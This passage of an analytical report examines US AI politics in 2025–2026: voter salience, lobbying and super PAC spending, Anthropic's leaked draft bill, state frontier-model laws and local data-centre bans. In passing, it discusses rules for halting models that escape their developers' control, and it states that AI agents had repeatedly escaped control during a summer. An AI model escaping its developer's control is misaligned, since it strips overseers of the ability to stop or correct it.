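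### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why salience might matter so much. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power, because hardly any voters followed the subject.

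Business has an advantage when an issue gets little public attention. A politician gains few votes by mastering a dull subject, so companies know far more about it than the people who regulate them. Governments ask company experts for advice and put them on the committees that draft the rules. Journalists depend on the same experts to explain the issue. Companies gain much of this influence without making donations or threats.

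When an issue becomes noisy, politicians have a reason to hire their own experts and to be seen opposing business, and rival parties start competing to offer tougher rules. Executive pay is Culpepper's main example. Voters were angry about it and could easily understand it, so managers found it harder to control than the takeover rules.

Businesses can keep some influence even then if the issue is complex. Voters can easily see whether a chief executive's pay has fallen, but few can tell whether an auditor's test of an AI model would detect a dangerous ability. A legislature can therefore satisfy public demand by passing a law that sounds impressive and leaving the important details to an agency. Most voters have stopped following the issue by the time the agency writes those details, while the companies are still paying attention.

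The FRONTIER Act would create this kind of opening by leaving much of the detail to the Commerce Department. The companies would have most of the relevant test results and many of the people able to interpret them. The theory predicts that public attention would do more to get the law passed than to make its regulations strict. A ban on a local data centre is much easier for the public to monitor, because residents can see whether anyone is building the centre.

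AI companies may also have allies whom takeover lawyers lacked. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that companies such as Amazon and Google draw political power from consumers who value their services and side with them against regulation. People who use an AI model every day might object if the government withdrew it. They would be less likely to miss a model they had never used, so a licence before release may be politically easier to enforce than a suspension afterwards.

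The theory only partly fits AI. By September 2026, the president and the heads of the largest companies were arguing about AI in public, so it was hardly a quiet subject, but few voters made it their main concern. Culpepper's argument depends on what voters notice, and senators may still have had little to lose by ignoring the details of an AI bill, even though AI was often in the news.

### What would happen to demand after a first law

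Most polls on AI regulation ask whether the government is doing enough. The answer depends on what people want and on what the government already does, so a new law can change it without changing anyone's ideal policy. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat for this reason in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). His model begins with a simple equation:

R = P\* − P,

where P\* is the policy people prefer, P is the policy they have and R is their relative preference, meaning how much more or less they want. When P rises and P\* stays the same, R falls. Politicians complete the circuit if they respond to R by adjusting policy.

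Wlezien and Stuart Soroka tested the model in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) with data on government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. Pollsters there had asked for decades whether governments were spending too much, too little or about the right amount on areas such as defence and health. After spending rose, usually fewer people wanted further increases. The reaction was strongest in the areas voters cared about most.

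Suppose that of every 100 voters, 10 want no AI rules, 15 want disclosure, 35 want mandatory testing, 30 want licensing and 10 want a pause. With no federal AI rules, 90 of them want more regulation. A disclosure law would reduce that number to 75. A testing law would reduce it to 40, with 35 satisfied and 25 thinking the government had gone too far. A majority would no longer want stricter rules, even though every voter still preferred the same policy as before.

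The drop could be larger or smaller than these numbers imply. Voters who hear that Congress has "regulated AI" may assume that the law is strict, in which case a disclosure law could reduce demand almost as much as a testing law. That would help companies that want to avoid licensing, and it gives supporters of stronger rules a reason to worry about a weak first law. But many people might not notice a law on frontier models, in which case demand would hardly fall. P\* could also rise if models became more capable or caused a serious accident. A law that cancelled strict state rules and put little in their place would reduce P for some voters and so increase their demand for regulation.

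Parties complicate the prediction further. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), by Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues, finds that the thermostat works differently across issues. Where the parties have well-known positions, people can guess where policy is heading from the president's party without following legislation, and they tend to move left under Republican presidents and right under Democratic ones. On issues that don't divide the parties, voters can't infer the direction of policy from who is president. In 2026, AI was still close to being such an issue. If the Democrats became known as the party of AI regulation, public demand for regulation might fall as soon as they won the presidency, whether or not they passed a law.

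### Whether voters or politicians move first

All the evidence on salience leaves cause and effect unclear. Politicians may act on an issue because voters have started to care about it, but voters may also start to care because politicians are talking about it. Or an accident may alarm both, leading to a law that would have passed even if the public had paid no attention.

*Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019) cites earlier research showing that when more people name a subject such as health or the environment as the country's most important problem, Congress tends to hold a larger share of its hearings on it. To find out whether legislators or the public took up topics first, the study compared the timing of Twitter messages from both groups in 2013 and 2014. Members of Congress were more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to lead it, even after the study accounted for news coverage.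 They followed their own supporters more closely than they followed the general public.

The timing of messages is good evidence about attention but weaker evidence about laws, since a tweet takes a politician almost no effort. There is also evidence that politicians influence public opinion. Page and Shapiro's later work found that short-term changes in opinion largely follow the news, especially reports of what experts, commentators and popular presidents say. A president who wants a law can campaign for it first, so that opinion changes before policy does and the public seems to have led the change even though it was following the president. Page and Shapiro's 1983 study checked whether policy changes came before opinion changes, but according to Wikisum it did not adequately account for such campaigns.

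For AI, both directions seem plausible. Lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, before most of the autumn's rise in public concern, so the sponsors were not responding to a large bloc of AI voters, although they may have expected one to appear. Company leaders and politicians who spent the autumn talking about AI probably caused some of the concern that followed.

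If politicians and company leaders created much of this attention, it could fade when they change the subject, and a party that chose to campaign on AI could bring it back. Leaders would find the concern harder to ignore if it came mainly from people's own experience. Researchers could learn more by comparing how members of Congress vote before and after a company announces a large data centre in their district. Companies choose sites mainly for land and electricity, not for the local member's views on AI, so a change in those members' votes would suggest that voters had influenced them. The comparison would still reveal more about the effect of concern over electricity bills than about the effect of concern over frontier models.

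## Lobbying and campaign money

In Gilens and Page's data, the positions of organised interests predicted policy better than the median earner's views did, but that finding doesn't show how companies get the policies they want when they succeed. They could persuade lawmakers before a vote, help elect friendly candidates, or influence which bills get written. AI companies and their investors tried all three in 2025 and 2026, often working against one another.

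### Who lobbies, and on what

Lobbyists must report each quarter who pays them, roughly how much, and which subjects and bills they worked on. They don't have to say which side they took or how they divided the money among subjects, so their reports are much better evidence of how much AI lobbying there is than of what it supports or opposes.

Truthout, citing the research group OpenSecrets, reports that 774 organisations had lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 such lobbyists, nearly 170 percent more than three years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported an AI issue even once, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) says data centres and self-driving vehicles counted as AI issues. Many of these lobbyists worked for hospitals, banks or media companies and probably never mentioned a frontier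 model.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). That growth rate implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the $37.2 million that the earlier analysis called a "record" for late 2025. The two analyses probably defined AI lobbying differently, so combining their figures into one trend would be a mistake.

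The companies that make frontier models spend less on lobbying than the older technology giants. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta also spent the most of the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But much of Meta's lobbying is about subjects other than AI. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, reports that Meta tried to amend a child safety bill to protect the industry from lawsuits.

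Lobbying spending by companies that specialize in AI is growing faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

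### Where the companies disagree

A main subject of AI lobbying in 2025 was whether federal law should override state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Investors and executives linked to OpenAI have funded a campaign for a single set of light national regulations. Anthropic has funded a group that wants stronger safeguards. That group has fought attempts to preempt state rules but would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

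Chip exports divide the industry differently. Anthropic wants tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes them, wants to sell them there. Nvidia's side won in December 2025, when negotiators left new limits on chip sales out of the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025).

The AI industry's political money goes to both supporters and opponents of regulation, contrary to what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Critics of the industry often add the two sides' money together. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That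 total includes money from Anthropic as well as from people linked to OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much these donors spent against regulation. The report also asserts that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, but it doesn't test whether the money caused the policies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Such drafts rarely become public, and this one shows a company trying to shape the options before Congress. The publication was also awkward for Anthropic, which had long argued for tough rules.

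Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds drew criticism, but they match California's law and are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The draft and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly in who decides that a model has crossed the threshold, and how quickly.

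| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, who can act before a hearing in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Who evaluates the largest developers | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who can update the standards | The Commerce Department, by regulation | Only Congress |
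| What states would lose | New rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar rules, and the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make blocking a model harder than it was under existing law.

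Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticised the rules for evaluators, which let a developer choose and pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Because the rules included no licences or minimum standards, Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their evaluators, but a lenient evaluator could lose its licence under that Act.

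Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the use of AI to automate AI research. These are real improvements, but they would depend on evaluators whose standards the government could not raise.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied a few days later. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said that the draft put months-old proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the preemption section so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

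Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do when officials try to stop an urgent danger in a workplace. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, so they can stop the danger before arguing about it. He also thought that ordinary workplace risks were a poor model for mistakes that nobody could undo.

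The two sides disagreed about how the draft would affect existing powers. Stanciuc reports it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Both could be right if an export restriction didn't count as a suspension.

Anthropic had good reason to fear government discretion, because the Commerce Department had imposed export licences on two of its models in June. The company may also have wanted to burden competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The draft doesn't fit that theory very well, since lenient evaluators and a high bar for blocking would help Anthropic's rivals too.

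As a third explanation, Cimino said that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also limit regulation. If so, the draft partly reflects what Anthropic thought Congress would accept. A company that underestimates what Congress would accept could still weaken the final law, because lawmakers may see little reason to demand more than a safety-minded company has asked for.

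The draft left out the newest ideas of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cimino said the company was still working out whether the proposals in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* could become law. On 30 November, in the essay's second part, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was voluntary, which places it at step 0 on the scale of restriction, and rivals remained free to continue.

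There is no sign yet that the leaked draft changed the leading bill. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act moved in the opposite direction, giving federal officials new powers and states more freedom. However, the public knows about the leaked draft only because somebody disclosed it. Drafts that nobody criticises may have more influence, and researchers seldom see them.

### The super PACs

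A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards. Each network has one group that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

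Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Earle calls Public First Action a super PAC and reports that it gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores. But Sledge notes that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Even if the nonprofit complied, Anthropic's money could have paid for its other work, freeing more of its other donations for campaigns.

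Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future supported the weaker version that became law but opposed Bores because he had pushed for a stricter one.

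Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, according to Stan, Sledge and Earle. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries. Earle attributes about $10 million to groups affiliated with Anthropic.

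Bores, a leading supporter of AI regulation, finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between regulation and no regulation. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. The candidates differed in many ways, so the result can't show whether the industry's attacks caused his defeat.

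The race may still have affected politicians elsewhere. A state legislator considering a run for Congress now knows that a strict AI bill can attract $8 million in hostile advertising. But it can also attract an even larger sum in support, and Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

### The November results

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny, and its network had reported $34 million in cash, so it wasn't short of money. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Spending on safe seats is also a cheap way to earn a future lawmaker's goodwill.

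The table shows the New York primary and the main general election races in which AI groups spent money at some stage. Most of the November figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The table gives two figures for South Carolina, about $4.1 million from White and $4.8 million from Stan.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
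| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's allies, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
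| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

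Public First called the November results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The results do show that the money could not guarantee a win. The Democrat won all six of the general elections in the table that had a Democratic candidate, including the one in Alabama where Public First had helped the Republican. Voters' views on AI may have mattered in some races, such as the one in South Carolina, where Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". But a national swing to the Democrats explains the results at least as well, and exit polls cannot separate the two.

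High win rates would have been little evidence of influence either, because a network can raise its win rate by backing likely winners. If a network backs 60 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance, we would expect 61 of the 68 to win, a success rate of 90 percent, even if its advertisements changed no votes. The crypto industry's Fairshake network, which AI donors copied, has used this strategy. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

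Advertising probably matters more in primaries, where most of the AI money went. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on voters' choices in general elections. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measure contests, where voters can't choose by party.

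### Whether money buys votes in Congress

Donors may care less about helping a candidate win than about what the winner does afterwards. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donating makes it easier to meet officials. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all campaign donors. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available in about 19 percent of the offices that knew about the donations and 5.5 percent of the others.

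Random selection makes this good evidence that offices give donors better access. The size of the effect is less certain, because only about 20 offices in total offered such a meeting. The experiment did not measure whether meetings changed anyone's vote. Its donors were ordinary constituents, and someone who has given $25 million to a super PAC would presumably get a meeting even more easily.

Evidence that contributions change votes is much weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three quarters of the cases, contributions either had no significant effect on lawmakers' votes or seemed to have the opposite effect to what donors wanted. They also argued that companies would give far more if donations reliably bought policies worth billions of dollars.

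Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used stock prices to test whether companies benefit from donating to candidates, including through favours that never appear in a vote. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020) compared companies whose preferred candidates had narrowly won with companies whose preferred candidates had narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If companies benefited from having their preferred candidates in office, shares in the first group should have gained more, but the study found no evidence that they did.

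These findings may not apply fully to AI. Most of the research is about donations from corporate PACs, which can give a candidate only $5,000 per election. A super PAC can threaten to spend a thousand times as much against an incumbent. The survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also suggests that donations can change congressional aides' minds about a bill.

Lobbying can also be worthwhile even if it hardly changes a bill's chances. In a study of energy legislation in 2007 and 2008, the economist Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet returned more than twice what companies spent because the policies were worth so much money. If an AI law would cost a company $1 billion, reducing the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $10 million, almost three times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half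 of 2026. A change that small would be nearly impossible to detect in the record of one bill.

The industry's record on preemption also suggests that money does not reliably buy votes, since Congress twice declined to enact it in 2025.

### Whether companies decide which bills get written

Companies have more opportunity to influence a bill while a few people are drafting it, before most members or voters have heard of it. Legislative offices are short of time and expertise, and lobbyists offer both. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them to get more done, and rarely try to convert opponents. This could explain why studies of votes find so little influence, since these lawmakers would have voted the same way without help but might not have written the bill.

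Hall and Frank Wayman had found evidence of this in *Buying Time* (1990), a study of three bills in House committees. Contributions did not appear to change members' votes, but members who supported the donors' position tended to do more work on the bills, such as negotiating and offering amendments, when they received more money. Contributions were not random, so this link may exist because donors gave to members who already planned to do that work.

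In 2013, The New York Times reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill to loosen rules on derivatives. Congress passed a version of the bill the following year by attaching it to a spending bill. The case shows that a company can write much of a law, though nobody knows what Congress would have passed without Citigroup's draft.

The same uncertainty applies to AI. Negotiators dropped limits on chip sales from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied, and Anthropic offered Congress a weaker alternative to the FRONTIER Act. Both cases are consistent with companies narrowing the options, but the negotiators may have had other reasons, and Anthropic's draft has had no visible effect. Members of Congress still introduced stricter bills for mandatory testing, emergency shutdowns and a halt to data-centre construction while AI lobbying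 was at its height.

Influence over how bills are drafted is therefore more plausible than influence over how legislators vote, but for AI the evidence for it consists of a few cases. This influence is probably strongest over details that few voters follow, such as who may evaluate a model and how much a court must defer to officials, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. These details matter because they could let a developer satisfy a popular requirement for independent testing by hiring an undemanding evaluator.

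## What states and localities have done

State governments offer a rough test of why Congress has not acted on AI. They deal with the same companies and much the same public, but almost none needs 60 percent of a chamber to pass a bill, and the president can't veto state laws. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, all at step 1 or 2 of the scale of restriction. Towns, counties and a few governors have gone much further against data centres by refusing permission to build them.

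### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which went further than any state law on frontier models enacted since. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

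The audit was a step 2 rule. The ban on unsafe releases came close to step 3, because a court could have ordered a developer to withhold a model, though no official had to approve the model before its release.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already weakened it with amendments in August 2024 that removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had done harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

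Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Three laws built on disclosure

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. It began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July, after an expert group convened by Newsom called for more transparency, Wiener added requirements for safety plans, incident reports and, starting in 2030, outside audits. Legislators dropped the audit requirement before the final vote.

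California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not let officials stop a release, so it is at step 1.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also made the law similar to California's, though New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours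 for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within its financial regulator.

Illinois included the audits that California had dropped from its law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits do not start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Apart from the audits, the three laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

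| Bill | Limit on release | Outside audit | Largest fine | Highest step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | No release at unreasonable risk | Yearly, from 2026 | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | 3, through the courts | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | None | Dropped before passage | $1 million | 1 | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | No release at unreasonable risk | None | $10 million, then $30 million | 3, through the courts | Amended at the governor's request |
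| RAISE Act, as amended | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | None | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 2 | Signed, July 2026 |

Developers release the same models across the country, so these laws affect people outside the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer could hardly avoid the laws by leaving. The largest companies already face rules at step 1 and will soon face rules at step 2, although federal law is still at step 0.

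### Licences, pauses and caps

In 2023, New York Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which would have required a licence for high-risk advanced systems and banned some kinds of AI. It did not pass either chamber. State legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, so there may have been similar proposals elsewhere. None of the three enacted laws includes a licence, a pause in training or a cap on capability.

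The two bills that came closest to banning unsafe releases passed the legislatures in California and New York, but the governors refused to accept the bans. Both governors were Democrats, and California is home to most of the leading AI companies. A governor in that position may fear losing jobs and tax revenue, agree with the companies' arguments or want their support, but the record of vetoes and amendments can't show which reason mattered most.

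In October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped their developers' control, Hashim expected stronger state laws soon.

### Refusing data centres

Opposition to data centres has led some places to refuse them. In June 2026, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban them permanently, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

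In November, supporters of limits on data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but the measures varied a lot in strength. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria among those that passed. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio alone had 21. Such measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so the results don't show how an average American town would vote.

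Most local restrictions come from councils and are temporary. Perkins Coie (2026) describes typical moratoria as study periods of 45 days to a year, during which planners write rules on matters such as noise, setbacks and who pays for grid improvements. Some last longer, such as the 18-month pause that Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted on data centres that use at least 25 megawatts (S&P Global, 2026).

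Nobody knows exactly how many local governments have restricted data centers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) put the number of local moratoria at 100 or more in July. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, cites a tracker of moratoria and ordinary regulations that had recorded 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 jurisdictions that had paused construction by September. That figure, from a company that monitors local government meetings, is hard to reconcile with Lansing's lower count three months later, which covers more kinds of measures. All three sources point to rapid growth, and hundreds of local restrictions of some kind is a safe estimate.

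### Statewide pauses

State legislatures have found it harder to stop data centre construction than towns have. By June 2026, legislators in at least 18 states had proposed a pause, and the bills had failed in six of them, according to TechRadar's *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers*. Maine's legislature passed a pause for data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

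New York got the first statewide data centre moratorium because its governor acted alone. On 14 July, Governor Hochul suspended state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that Hochul expected the study to take about a year but set no deadline. A stricter bill would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and require public hearings before the state approves new permits, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

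Texas is the more surprising case because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, with an election coming, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's grid until officials had audited their use of power, water and tax breaks. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Abbott added environmental permits to the pause in September. About 300 large projects could face delays, but the August order left many others alone, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Abbott lost the election to a Democrat who had taken a hard line on data centres.

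Oregon's governor has also asked a state regulator to pause permits, and Lansing reports that almost a dozen governors of both parties, besides Hochul, have signed orders limiting construction or tax incentives. More than three quarters of Californians oppose new data centres in their region, yet Governor Newsom signed new regulations on them in September without supporting a moratorium.

### What the cancellations add up to

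Cancellations were rare until recently. Uptime Intelligence (2026) cites figures from the news site Heatmap showing that local opposition ended two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The estimates for 2026 are much larger but disagree with one another:

- Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed from January to March.
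- For April to June, the same group's figures were 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).
- From July to September, community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*.
- For the same three months, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the halted investment at $64 billion, while Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts it at about $130 billion.

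Totals that include delays as well as cancellations are higher, but a delayed project may still go ahead. The value of projects is also hard to measure, because Heatmap News found that only about 60 percent disclose their planned investment. It considers its total of $260 billion for the first nine months of 2026 an undercount. But developers may propose more sites than they mean to use, so some of the cancelled projects might never have been built.

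### Why data centres came first

Limits on data centres have gone further than limits on AI models, although more people want stronger AI regulation than oppose new data centres in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. On building new data centres in their area, 49 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and 30 percent were neutral.

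A Gallup poll published in May found nearly three quarters of Americans opposed to local data centres, including more than 60 percent of Republicans, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Opposition may have grown since the Annenberg survey, but much of the difference between the two polls probably comes from Annenberg's neutral option. Among people who took a side in that survey, 70 percent were opposed (49 out of 70).

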